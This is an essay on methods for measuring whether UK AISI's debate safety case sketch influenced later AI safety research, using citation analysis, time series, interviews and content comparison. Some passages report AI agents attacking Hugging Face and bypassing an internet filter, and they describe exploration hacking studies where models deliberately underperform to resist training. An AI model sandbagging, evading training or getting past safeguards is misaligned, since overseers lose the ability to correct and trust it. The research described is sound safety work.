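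The distinction between what the protocol needs to be useful and what it needs to be safe is the idea most likely to have come from drafting a safety case. Someone writing a safety case has to know whether a failed assumption makes a system dangerous or only unhelpful. Brown-Cohen and Irving stress that stability matters for completeness but not for soundness, meaning that a dishonest prover cannot expect to profit. But Beth Barnes wrote in the comments that she had always regarded obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. If she did, the distinction could also have come from the earlier debate work.

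In 2025, Irving and Barnes were recalling views they had held earlier, so their comments are weaker evidence than documents from the time. Even so, drafting the safety case sketch probably did not supply the protocol's central ideas. It may have affected how the researchers explained stability, or given them a reason to finish sooner. The edit histories of the sketch and the protocol paper could test this. If a definition in the paper changed a few days after the drafters identified a gap, and messages from that week linked the two, drafting would have made the work more precise. Without those records, a modest influence remains possible.

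### Testing for a change in the number of papers

Dating projects one by one takes a lot of work, and many researchers won't remember when they started. A cheaper approach is to count the papers on a gap in each quarter and look for a change after the sketch. Interrupted time series analysis does this while allowing for the trend that was already there. The usual equation is:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D_t + β₃(t − T)D_t + e_t

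Here Y_t is the number of papers in quarter t, and T is the first quarter after the sketch. D_t is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the sketch, and e_t is random variation. The level term, β₂, is the jump at T, and the slope term, β₃, is the change in trend from then on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers publish 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 papers on stability in the six quarters before a sketch, then 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 in the six quarters after it. The count grows by one paper each quarter throughout. The earlier trend, with β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 1, therefore predicts every later count exactly, and β₂ and β₃ are both zero. Comparing only the averages, which rise from 5.5 to 11.5, would make the sketch appear to have more than doubled output.

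If the later counts were instead 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, the level term would be 3 and the slope term would be 0. Counts of 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 would give no jump but a slope term of 1. For a sketch, a gradual rise is more plausible than a jump, because people need time to read it, start a project and finish a paper.

An immediate jump in related publications after a sketch appears would suggest work that was already under way. In May 2025, UK AISI said it would publish a series of posts on open problems over the coming weeks, and a reply under its agenda promised one on systematic human error within about a week. Their authors had planned these posts alongside the sketch, though they would look like a burst of follow-up work.

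For debate, the main obstacle is the small number of papers. The two main earlier papers on the theory aren't enough to estimate a trend, and low counts vary a lot by chance. If a topic averages two papers a year and they appear independently, about one year in seven will have four or more. A reviewer could easily mistake such a year for a doubling caused by a sketch.

Fast growth creates a different problem, because the equation assumes a straight line. Suppose the yearly count doubles from 2 to 4 to 8, then reaches 16 in the year after a sketch. The growth rate has not changed, but a straight line through the first three years predicts about 11 papers in the fourth, so the analysis would wrongly attribute about five papers to the sketch. A model of percentage growth would avoid this error, but with three or four data points it is hard to tell which model is right.

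Publication delays vary too. If projects on a gap take between 6 and 18 months, no project prompted by the debate sketch would have produced a paper before November 2025, and the slowest would still be unpublished in October 2026. An analyst who looks for a jump in May 2025 will count too many older projects and miss some of the new ones. It would be better to move T later or, where the records allow, to count project starts. For debate, I would give more weight to a dozen well-dated projects than to any fitted curve.

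### Other events around the same time

Even a clear change in trend after May 2025 would not show that the sketch caused it, because AISI published its research agenda, which drew on the sketch, in the same week and invited grant applications. A theorist who started working on one of the sketch's gaps in June may have read the sketch, read only the agenda, or wanted the funding.

The prover-estimator preprint then gave researchers another reason to work on stability. Under a post about the preprint, Irving invited people to collaborate with AISI and mentioned grants of up to £200,000. He also encouraged Barnes and Pfau to discuss experiments with human judges, and Barnes agreed. If the two later published such an experiment, these comments would be a useful early record of its origins. They would also make the preprint a strong alternative to the sketch as an explanation for the experiment,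 because the conversation began with the preprint.

Researchers who began work on containing AI agents after two security incidents in 2026 had an obvious reason to do so, even if they had never read a sketch. OpenAI (2026) concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July. In September, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI had stopped a training run after an agent got past an internet filter.

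The incidents explain work on some gaps better than work on others. Buhl and colleagues work through only the first of the three threats they name: false research papers, malicious code hidden in the output, and escape from the datacentre. If research on escape increased in late 2026, the incidents would explain the increase at least as well as the sketch would. A rise in theorems about stability would be much harder to attribute to the incidents. Work that began before 11 July 2026 could not have come from the attack on Hugging Face.

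To use these differences, a reviewer can list each event with its date and the gaps it should affect. If work increases on every safety topic at once, a general cause such as public alarm or new money is more likely than the sketch. If work increases mainly on stability and on debaters who use one term in two senses, the debate programme is a more likely source, though the effects of the sketch and the preprint would still be hard to separate.

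If a large AI developer or a government asked for safety cases before training could continue, researchers would have a reason to present existing projects as contributions to one. The number of papers using the term would then rise even if nobody had changed what they were working on.

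## Citations and researchers' own statements

Researchers sometimes say what influenced them, by citing a document or by describing its effect in a paper, talk or online comment. They know more about their own reasons than a reviewer can work out from dates and author lists. But they forget where ideas came from, cite work out of courtesy, and have a motive to be generous to a sketch if its authors' employer gives out grants. Citations and statements are both declared influence, a claim that a reviewer still has to check.

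### How to trace citations

The first step is to collect every paper that cites the sketch. A search for one document will miss some, because the debate sketch exists in several forms. Buhl and colleagues revised the preprint two days after they submitted it. UK AISI also published a mildly edited version on a forum, alongside a separate post about its research agenda. A researcher who read only the agenda may cite the agenda, even if the idea came from the sketch.

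The reviewer then sets aside self-citations, meaning citing papers that share at least one author with the sketch. These are worth checking separately because a sketch can also change its own writers' research, but they don't show whether it reached anyone else.

For each remaining paper, the reviewer finds every sentence that mentions the sketch, and notes which section it is in and how many other works the authors cite for the same point. The reviewer then codes the function of each mention:

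- Background: the authors cite the sketch as part of the literature.
- Motivation: they use it to argue that their problem matters.
- Source of the problem statement: they take their question from it, in roughly the form the sketch gave it.
- Assumption adopted: they build on one of its definitions, conditions or scenarios.
- Contrast: they describe its argument in order to say what it leaves out.

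Relabeling is most likely to appear in a paper's stated motivation. A team that has finished its experiments on exploration hacking can easily add a sentence saying that a government institute considers the problem important. An assumption adopted from the sketch is harder to fake, because the rest of the paper has to use it. A simple check is to reread the paper without the citation. If nothing else would need to change, the citation is perfunctory and is little evidence that the sketch affected the work.

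Coding takes judgment, so two people should code the same mentions separately, using rules they wrote down beforehand. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading if one code is much more common than the others, because the coders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of mentions on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

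Suppose two coders sort 40 mentions into "background" and "source of the problem". Both choose background for 28 mentions and both choose source for 4. They disagree on the other 8, with 4 in each direction. They agree on 32 of 40, so p_o is 0.8. Each coder uses "background" 80% of the time, so p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. The 12 mentions that at least one coder classed as a source matter most for judging influence, and the coders agreed on only 4 of them, despite agreeing on 80% of mentions overall.

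Kappa isn't much use for a handful of papers. If one coder labels all six mentions as background, and the other labels five as background and one as a source, they agree on five of the six but kappa is 0. For a sketch with few citations, it is better to publish each sentence beside its code so that readers can disagree. A language model could code thousands of mentions in a larger literature, but the reviewer should test it against human coders in the same way, particularly on the rare codes.

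### What citing papers take from the debate sketch

A few theory papers from the second half of 2026 cite the sketch for different purposes. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on interactive proofs, replaces the two debaters with a single powerful prover that tries to convince a weaker verifier that an answer is right. Its related work section cites the sketch for the obfuscated arguments problem, together with Beth Barnes's 2020 post and the prover-estimator paper. This citation is background, because Barnes's post described the problem more than four years before the sketch came out and would support the sentence on its own.

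*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites the same three works as *How to Avoid Debate* for the same problem, in almost the same words. Guan and colleagues say they build on a recent construction by Chen, Kalai and Xi, which appears to be the one in *How to Avoid Debate*. If so, Kalai and Xi worked on both papers and probably carried the citation over from one to the other. A citation count would record two uses of the sketch, although Kalai and Xi may have decided to cite it only once. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites both the sketch and *How to Avoid Debate*, so the sketch citation could have been copied from there. A reviewer should compare the citing sentences in the two papers before counting this citation as independent.

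Guan and colleagues use a different AISI text much more. They study proofs that "relativize", meaning that the guarantee holds whatever black box the computation consults, such as a human judge or an outside database. They quote AISI's team saying that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement affects the whole paper, because some of the best-known theorems about interactive proofs don't meet it.

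Two careful coders could still disagree about that citation. One might call it an assumption adopted, because the authors accept the requirement and design their protocol around it. The other might call it motivation, because the authors give their own reason for the requirement (nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do) before adding that AISI "even writes" the same thing, which suggests they already held the view. Under either code, the credit goes to a text on interactive proofs, not to the sketch. The research question came from work by Chen, Kalai and Xi, who had shown how to do without an honest debater, but only with a lot of work by the verifier. Guan and colleagues wanted to reduce that work.

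*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses the sketch for contrast. It says debate-based safety cases connect success in debate to honesty, under further assumptions about training and deployment. It then raises a "complementary concern" that honest debaters who keep to the task may still reveal information in the transcript that they should not. That concern is close to the last of the sketch's five research areas, the step from honesty to alignment.

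Deleting the sketch would weaken this paper's explanation of its concern, which relies partly on a comparison with the sketch's argument. But the comparison is in the related work section, which authors often write late. The researchers may have started with hidden objectives in debate and found the sketch when they looked for work to contrast with their result. An early draft or a grant proposal could show which came first.

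Two of the three coded citations by outsiders are therefore background, and they are worded almost identically. None of the three credits the sketch as the source of the problem that the paper tries to solve. The papers are few, all on theory, and all published within about four months, so this share can't be used to estimate how often people in general cite the sketch perfunctorily. Experimental work on exploration hacking or human judges might use the sketch quite differently.

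The prover-estimator paper is excluded as a self-citation because Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both it and the sketch, but it shows why a reviewer should search the full reference list. In their introduction and related work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss the 2018 debate proposal, doubly-efficient debate and Barnes's post, but not the sketch. In the July 2026 version, they cite the sketch in the closing discussion as an outline of what an overall safety case using debate might look like. They present their protocol as a contribution to the theory and add that "the full safety case sketch has a lot more holes to fill".

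Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the sketch accurately. In the introduction, they trace the problem to the earlier debate literature, and in the discussion, they explain where the result fits in a larger argument. They have not relabeled their work, since they never suggest that the sketch prompted it. If the same sentence had been in the first paragraph, a coder might have read it as motivation and credited the sketch with a project that began before it.

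For two of the remaining holes, systematic human error and debaters who hide information in their subclaims, the sketch cites separate posts by Irving and by Pfau and Irving. UK AISI published both posts in the same forum series as the sketch. Researchers who take up either problem will probably cite the post about it, since it explains the problem in more detail. A search for citations of the sketch alone would miss work that cites only the posts.

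### Influence that leaves no citation

A missing citation doesn't show that the authors hadn't seen the sketch. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies stability, one of the sketch's gaps, but doesn't mention the sketch in its introduction or discussion of related work. Yet its four authors, Jonah Brown-Cohen and the three theorists who corrected the prover-estimator proof, must have known about the sketch, because they all co-wrote the July 2026 paper that cites it.

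Even so, the sketch probably wasn't their source, because they credit the notion of stability to the prover-estimator paper, which explains their questions well. In its discussion section, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had asked whether the stability condition was necessary. They also wrote that they believed the best that could be expected was an average-case guarantee, one that holds across many questions but not for each one.

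Li and colleagues found a debate protocol with a guarantee for every individual question. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims. The other either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to dispute next. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol for the same problems can be substantially more efficient if it treats human judgment as a black box. Someone who had read only the prover-estimator paper could have come up with this whole project.

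In other cases, the sketch may have influenced the intermediate document. In its call for proposals for the Alignment Project, UK AISI asks for experiments on how small perturbations affect oversight protocols. The call lists this among questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work, and recommends that applicants read the sketch and the prover-estimator paper. Suppose a psychologist wins a grant, runs the experiment, cites the prover-estimator paper for its definition of stability and thanks AISI for funding. The sketch may have shaped the call and therefore the experiment, but it wouldn't appear in her references. To check, a reviewer would have to read her acknowledgments, find the call and ask AISI how the question got into it.

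Conversations leave even less of a record. In the comments on the forum version of the sketch, a critic argued that fully solving exploration hacking would be almost as hard as solving alignment in general. The critic said they had already raised these concerns in a call with the authors. Either side could have changed its plans after that call without having a document to cite.

Citation habits also make researchers in some fields less likely to cite the sketch. A theorist has to cite the paper whose definition she uses, but not the document that persuaded her the definition was worth studying. Citation counts therefore tend to underestimate how much a sketch affects researchers' choice of problems, which is what AISI hopes to influence.

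### Testing what researchers say

Buhl and colleagues write that producing the sketch "gave us ideas for further research directions". This is some evidence, since they are describing their own thinking. But they don't say which ideas, and the sentence immediately follows one expressing their optimism about sketches as a research tool. To test the claim, a reviewer would need a particular idea, the date the authors had it, and some record of what they were planning before.

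Statements made before an outcome is known are usually more reliable than later recollections, because the speaker can't yet adjust them to fit the result. The sketch contains several such statements about its authors' plans. They say they were already working on "unexploitable search", which aims to stop a model from misusing the freedom that a loosely specified task leaves it, so the published sketch can't have prompted that project, although drafting it might have. They also say they were planning more work on a safety case for automated alignment research, and that work on aiming for honesty instead of correctness was still to come.

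A reviewer can now look for that work. If it exists, the idea dates from May 2025 or earlier. Otherwise, the researchers may have had the idea while writing and never acted on it, in which case the sketch changed only their stated plans.

Pfau's talk is useful in a similar way. He presented safety cases as his team's agenda before the sketch came out, so the sketch's reception can't have persuaded the team to adopt them.

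Early statements are less helpful if they are vague or undated, and old forum comments often lose their dates when websites copy them. In one such copy, Irving writes, "We do know a different protocol with better properties (coming soon)". His profile on the same page lists his employer as the AI Safety Institute, which suggests the copy is from before February 2025, when the name changed. The protocol could well be prover-estimator debate, but he doesn't name it, so the comment adds little to the better-dated evidence.

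A statement is also more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. AISI's concession that the problems in its agenda were not new is believable partly because a team promoting a new method would rather have used it to find new problems.

In a reply under the forum version of the sketch, a commenter who was apparently one of the authors agreed with a sceptic that the fourth key claim, that the deployment setting can tolerate some errors, was the weakest part. The commenter said they had spent less time on it because they eventually wanted to deal with settings where errors are not tolerable, and had treated it as a stop-gap so that they could concentrate on getting the rest right.

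The amount of detail in the sketch therefore partly reflects what its authors wanted to work on. If later papers concentrate on training and neglect deployment, the authors' prior agenda could explain both the sketch's emphasis and the papers, so the similarity alone doesn't establish that researchers followed the sketch.

In the most direct statement about a change of mind, a reply under AISI's agenda post, the writer credits "this exercise" with a new view of exploration hacking. The writer is very probably Geoffrey Irving. The reply links to a post on his X account, and in it the writer promises a short piece on systematic human error. A comment under the sketch contains nearly the same promise, which another commenter there attributes to "Geoffrey". Irving then wrote the piece, according to the reference list of the prover-estimator paper.

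The statement is harder to interpret because of who made it. He was a debate theorist, and a better debate protocol would not by itself prevent exploration hacking, so he was conceding something when he said this problem was larger than he had thought. But he also had a stake in the success of safety case sketches, and he was answering a reader who doubted debate and liked the subproblems. It was easy for him to agree that the exercise had been useful beyond debate, and he called the change encouraging.

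I accept that Irving's estimate changed, because he volunteered the point soon after the sketch appeared, before there was any later research to take credit for. But a changed estimate doesn't show that his research plans changed, and "this exercise" could mean the sketch or the agenda as a whole. His reply would be evidence of redirection only if he or his colleagues had started, funded or dropped a project because of the new estimate.

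### Asking what researchers would otherwise have done

Interviews can get closer to the counterfactual than documents can, if the interviewer asks about it carefully. Someone who hears at the outset that the interview is about a sketch's influence will probably look for some influence to report. So it is better to start with the history of the project and leave the sketch until later:

1. What were you working on in April 2025, and what did you expect to do next?
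2. When did you first hear of this problem, and from whom?
3. What other projects did you consider, and why did you choose this one?
4. Did you read the sketch, the agenda or the funding call? What did you change afterwards?
5. What would you have done that year if the sketch had not existed?
6. Do you have a proposal, an email or notes from the time that show your plans?

The fifth question is the most important, but people are likely to answer it badly because they have to guess what they would have done otherwise. The interviewer can check their answer against their answers to the first and third questions. If a theorist says that she would have worked on auctions, but her only proposal from that spring is about debate, the interviewer should ask again. It also helps to interview co-authors separately and to use an interviewer who doesn't work for AISI, since researchers who hope for another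 grant may flatter a funder.

Besides asking for an account of what happened, the interviewer can ask project leaders how likely they were to have done the same work without the sketch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders of five projects on stability answer 90%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%. The expected number of projects that the sketch caused is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9, or 1.8 out of five. If each leader overstated the sketch's influence by ten percentage points, the figure falls to 1.3. Both figures are rough, but they are more informative than a citation count, which would be five if all the teams cited the sketch out of courtesy and zero if none cited it.

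Interviewing only people who worked on a gap would leave out everyone who read the sketch and did nothing. Some of them may have decided against a project because they concluded from the sketch that it was too hard or that AISI was already handling it. That would also be an effect of the sketch, though not one AISI wanted.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty in judging whether lists of research priorities work. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance has patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a health condition. Counting later studies that match a top ten would repeat the mistake of counting papers that match a gap. Comparing questions that narrowly made the list with questions that narrowly missed it would be more informative. Researchers should have found the two groups about equally attractive beforehand, so a large difference in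 later work would suggest that the list caused it.

AISI could make a similar comparison possible by recording the problems it considered and left out. Its agenda already allows a weaker comparison. AISI's team admitted that many of the listed problems were not yet concrete enough to work on, and promised to update the list as it wrote them up. A reviewer could compare the problems AISI wrote up early with those that remained one-line entries for a year. But the team probably wrote first about the problems it was already working on, so the reviewer should exclude papers by AISI and its close collaborators from the comparison.

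## Comparing the content of research before and after a sketch

Researchers may misremember why they took up a problem, but their papers record what they did. The most direct test for relabeling is to remove the safety case vocabulary from a paper and compare what is left with the same team's earlier work. If only the vocabulary has changed, the team has relabeled its research, even if its members cite the sketch or say in interviews that it influenced them.

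### Removing the vocabulary

The reviewer picks the team's last substantial project before the sketch and its first one afterwards. For each, the reviewer writes down in plain words the question, method, data and result that would count as success, without mentioning gaps, numbered claims or safety cases.

In an invented example, a team asks people in 2024 to judge debates about short stories and measures how often they pick the right answer. In 2026 it publishes a paper that it presents as evidence for C4.5, the debate sketch's claim that human judgments are free of large systematic error. The team has relabeled its work, because the new paper reports the same measurement on the same kind of debate and changes only the vocabulary.

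Suppose instead that the 2026 paper measured whether judges make the same mistakes, and the team counted the study as a success only if it put an upper limit on those shared mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so shared errors are the ones that matter for C4.5, and a simple accuracy score can't isolate them. The question and the standard of success would have changed, though the people and the stories would be the same. This would probably be sharpening, since the team would still see an answer as progress on its old question.

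Some of a sketch's terms can't be removed without removing part of the research. For example, "stability" names a condition in a theorem, and the theorem makes no sense without that condition. As a workable rule, a term is only a label if replacing it with an older or plainer one wouldn't require changing any experiment, definition or proof.

A project can change its label, its content, both or neither:

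| | Work unchanged | Work changed |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety case label** | Continuation | Unlabeled change, including redirected work that never mentions the sketch |
| **New safety case label** | Relabeling | Labeled change, including redirected work that uses the sketch's terms |

The right-hand column contains only candidates for redirection, because teams also change direction for reasons unrelated to a sketch. A search for the phrase "safety case" misses the top row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds eight relabeled papers and four that report changed work. Another six teams changed direction after reading the sketch but wrote up their results in the language of complexity theory. Counting the search results would give 12 cases of influence when there were at most ten, and the search would have found only four of those.

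### Measuring how far a team has moved

With many teams to compare, a reviewer may want a number for how much each one's research has changed. One option is to sort each team's projects by topic and work out the share of its effort that went to each topic before and after the sketch. If a is the list of shares before and b the list after, topic distance is one minus their cosine similarity:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

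The dot product a · b is the sum, across all topics, of each topic's share in one period multiplied by its share in the other. ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares in a, and ‖b‖ is the same for b. The distance is 0 if the two periods have the same mix of topics and 1 if they have no topic in common.

Suppose a team divides its time between debate protocols, experiments with human judges, and exploration hacking. Its shares are a = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) before a sketch and b = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) afterwards. The dot product a · b is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.19, and the lengths of a and b are about 0.678 and 0.735. The cosine similarity is therefore about 0.38, and the topic distance is about 0.62. A team that only relabeled its work would have the same shares in both periods and a topic distance of 0.

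Teams change topics even without a sketch, so the reviewer needs a comparison group of similar teams that the sketch probably didn't reach. If their average distance over the same period was 0.25, subtracting it from the first team's distance leaves 0.37 as the estimated effect of the sketch. This assumes that without the sketch, the first team would have moved as far as the comparison group did. The reviewer can check whether they moved by similar amounts in earlier periods, but a match would only make the assumption more plausible, not prove it. If some of the comparison teams had read the sketch, the subtraction would probably remove part of its effect.

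Subtracting distances also ignores direction. Suppose the comparison teams started from the same mix and also shifted towards exploration hacking, moving to (0.34, 0.20, 0.46). Their distance is 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if they had moved to (0.26, 0.65, 0.09), mostly towards experiments with judges. The subtraction gives 0.37 in both cases, even though the general trend explains much more of the first team's shift in the first case. The first team raised its share of work on exploration hacking by 60 percentage points. In the first case the comparison teams raised theirs by 36 points, which leaves 24 that the general trend doesn't explain. In the second case their share fell by a point, which leaves 61. The change in the share of work on the sketch's gaps is therefore worth reporting alongside the distance.

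The result also depends on how finely the reviewer divides the topics. If everything above counts as "debate", the comparison will show no change. Sharpening will usually score close to 0 on any list of topics.

### What references can show

References can be used to measure movement without sorting papers by hand. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) compares the journals a paper cites with the journals its author cited in earlier work. Its measure, pivot size, is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 if the author cites the same mix of journals as before and 1 if the journals are entirely different. Hill and colleagues started from 45.2 million papers published between 1970 and 2020, each with at least five references, and did a similar analysis for patents.

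They found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. This pivot penalty appeared in nearly every field and grew over the five decades. It also applied when outside events pushed or drew researchers into a new area, including COVID-19 research.

If the same is true of AI safety, redirected teams will tend to produce less influential papers than teams that stayed where they were. A reviewer who looked only at highly cited follow-up work would then underestimate how much research was redirected. The error would be largest for the people AISI most wants to recruit, such as complexity theorists, because taking up alignment is a large pivot for them.

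Relabeling has little effect on pivot size. Suppose a team always cites 40 works, spread evenly over 20 journals, and then adds two courtesy references to a new journal. Its pivot size rises from 0 to only about 0.02. But the measure could easily miss real changes in AI safety, where researchers on different topics cite the same preprint server, conferences and forums. A team could move from debate to interpretability and hardly change the venues it cites. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, a review published by The Unjournal (2025), raises a related concern, questioning the choice of journals over fields. For safety research, comparing the individual works cited, or topics that a reader has assigned, would be better.

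### Why new wording can look like new work

Software can also compare the text of abstracts directly. It turns each abstract into a list of numbers, such as a count of every word, and applies the same cosine formula. This is practical for thousands of papers, but it measures wording, which relabeling changes.

Suppose an abstract has ten content words, each used once, and the team replaces six of them with terms from a sketch while describing the same experiment. Four of the ten words still match, so the similarity is 0.4 and the distance is 0.6, almost the same as the 0.62 for the team that moved most of its effort to another topic. Language models can produce lists of numbers that depend less on exact words, but an abstract that presents an old experiment as part of a safety case still differs in meaning from one that doesn't.

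A reader can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real change. A team that has published several papers on debate might start a different kind of experiment by replacing its AI judges with human ones, yet write a nearly identical abstract.

Methods sections are more useful than abstracts because authors write abstracts partly to persuade readers that the work matters, while a methods section has to describe the work in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The reviewer should remove author names, dates, safety case terms and the names of AI models from the methods sections, then give them to coders in random order and ask them to compare the question, method, data and measure of success in each pair. Model names can reveal when a paper came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, for example, so coders would know that a paper testing it came out after the debate sketch.

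Some of the pairs should consist of two papers that the same team wrote before the sketch. These show how often coders see a change when the sketch can't have caused one. For example, if coders saw a new question in 30% of those pairs and in 50% of the pairs that span the sketch, only the extra 20 points would need explaining. After the coding, the reviewer can ask the coders to guess which paper in each pair came later. If they usually guess right, they may have used clues that the reviewer forgot to remove.

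### How economists separated real research from relabeled spending

In economics, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated the share of relabeled work in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. They studied InnoCom, a programme that cut corporate income tax to 15% for firms that spent enough on research and development (R&D). The standard rate was 25% from 2008 onwards. To qualify, large firms had to spend at least 3% of their sales on R&D, medium firms 4% and small firms 6%. A firm just below its threshold could save a lot of tax by reclassifying a small amount of other spending as R&D.

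Chen and colleagues used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not above the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before 2008 and didn't cluster at the old threshold. They began to cluster at 3% after a tax reform ended their advantage.

The economists estimated what firms would have reported without the programme by fitting a smooth curve to firms too far from the threshold to have responded, and extending it across the range in between. They concluded that in 2011 the programme had raised reported R&D in that range by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium firms and 10% for small ones.

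To find out how much of this was real, they looked at firms' other administrative expenses. Chinese accounting rules count R&D as an administrative expense, along with items such as office salaries and business travel. If a firm reclassifies a travel bill as research, its reported R&D rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. Those other expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, or 26% of the R&D they needed to qualify. There was no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures or other kinds of expense.

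The drop alone doesn't give the share of R&D that was relabeled, because the firms that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs the cost of real research against the cost of relabeling. They chose the model's parameters to reproduce the crowding, the drop in other expenses, and the relationship between R&D and productivity. They estimated that, on average, 24.2% of reported R&D was relabeled.

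They acknowledge that the drop has other possible explanations. A firm might have cut its travel budget to pay for real research, or started to record research properly after years of listing it as another expense. Similarly, if a laboratory published fewer papers on "robustness" and more on "safety cases", its researchers might have changed what they study or only what they call it.

Nobody keeps comparable accounts for safety research, such as an audited record of how all researchers divide their time among fixed categories, so a reviewer can't check whether time reported under a new heading has disappeared from an old one. There is also no threshold at which the label starts to bring a reward, and no measure like productivity for testing whether the relabeled work had any effect. The 24.2% figure can't be applied to safety research either, because the incentives are so different. Chinese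 firms stood to gain a large tax cut but had to pass an audit, while a safety researcher can add a sentence about a sketch without an audit and may get no reward for it.

### Exploration hacking before and after May 2025

Exploration hacking is a good gap to try the content test on, because researchers wrote about it before the debate sketch and have run experiments on it since. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where training strengthens behaviours that earn a reward, but only if the model tries them.

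Much of the earlier writing was conceptual. In 2023 Evan Hubinger warned that a model could use exploration hacking to defeat tests for dangerous capabilities, and in March 2025 Ryan Greenblatt published notes on countermeasures. The closest experiments were described in other terms. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) singles out two projects from 2024. In the work on password-locked models, researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and reinforcement learning largely recovered the hidden abilities. In the work on sleeper agents, researchers gave models an unwanted behaviour that appeared only after a trigger, and reinforcement learning without the trigger largely failed to remove it.

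The argument in the debate sketch needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up high rewards by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues also thought it would be useful to have model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad behaviour to study it.

Jang and colleagues built such models by training mid-sized reasoning models to underperform on chosen tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the ability. They counted a model as resistant only if it kept underperforming under training that improved an ordinary model, or that improved the same model in another context. Some models met this standard, but other AI systems could usually detect them, and training on examples of good work soon restored the missing ability.

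| | Password-locked models (2024) | Debate sketch (May 2025) | Jang and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can training recover an ability that a model hides? | Has the model left high rewards unexplored? | Can a model resist training by limiting what it tries? |
| Setting | Models that imitate a weaker model | Two debaters and a human judge | Single reasoning models on coding and biosecurity tests |
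| Measure of success | The hidden ability returns | Evidence that no large reward remains | The chosen ability stays low while others hold up |

The 2026 experiments differ from the 2024 experiments in more than name. Their models underperform deliberately instead of imitating a weaker model, and the main result is the opposite of the result for password-locked models. In a forum summary, Jang and colleagues call their study the first empirical investigation of exploration hacking. The claim would be narrower without that term, because the 2024 researchers had already tested whether reinforcement learning could recover a hidden ability.

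Jang and colleagues also went beyond model organisms and tested whether existing models would engage in exploration hacking without special training. The sketch had stated that its writers knew very little about how serious the problem was. In one test, 12 leading models could read files about their own supposed training. A judging model classed 23.3% of the trials as exploration hacking when the files contained the most information and 17.9% when they contained the least. Many models reasoned about the training but did not underperform on purpose.

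The work fills part of the gap, but the debate sketch doesn't seem to have shaped it much. The main text cites the sketch three times, to say that exploration hacking could undermine safety cases that rely on debate and that AISI considers the problem important. Removing those sentences would not change any of the experiments, none of which uses debate. The team modeled one of its settings on a 2025 proposal for estimating the worst that openly released models could do, which is closer to Hubinger's concern than to the one in the sketch.

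The two documents also use "exploration hacking" differently. For Jang and colleagues, a model can be exploration hacking even if it earns almost the highest possible reward, as long as it steers training towards behaviour it prefers and the developer doesn't want. An exploration guarantee of the kind the sketch asks for wouldn't catch such a model, because the model hasn't passed up any reward. The sketch instead relies here on a debate game in which only honest play earns a high reward. Software that compared abstracts would find the term in both literatures and miss this difference.

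Comparing the team with its own past is harder, because its earliest work on the problem may not predate the sketch. *Model Organisms of Exploration Hacking*, a set of hackathon slides from 2025 by Jang, Braun and Falck, already asks whether models can sabotage reinforcement learning, using multiplication problems and a toy game in place of real training. *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking*, a post that preceded the 2026 paper, mentions a research note from the previous summer. The method changed a lot between the slides and the paper, but the question hardly changed. Pilot projects often grow this way, so a large change in method doesn't by itself suggest outside influence.

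The presentation did change between the papers. The abstract of Braun, Jang and colleagues' workshop paper, *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, opens with the need to evaluate dangerous capabilities accurately, while the 2026 paper's abstract opens with the role of reinforcement learning in reasoning, agents and alignment. Both papers test whether models can resist training on the same set of biosecurity questions.

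The project could also have come from elsewhere. All three of its supervisors worked on it while at Google DeepMind, and the team cites that company's April 2025 report on AGI safety for the importance of testing reinforcement learning against such failures. One of the supervisors, David Lindner, also co-wrote the 2024 sketch on scheming, so if a safety case sketch did influence the project, it may not have been the one about debate.

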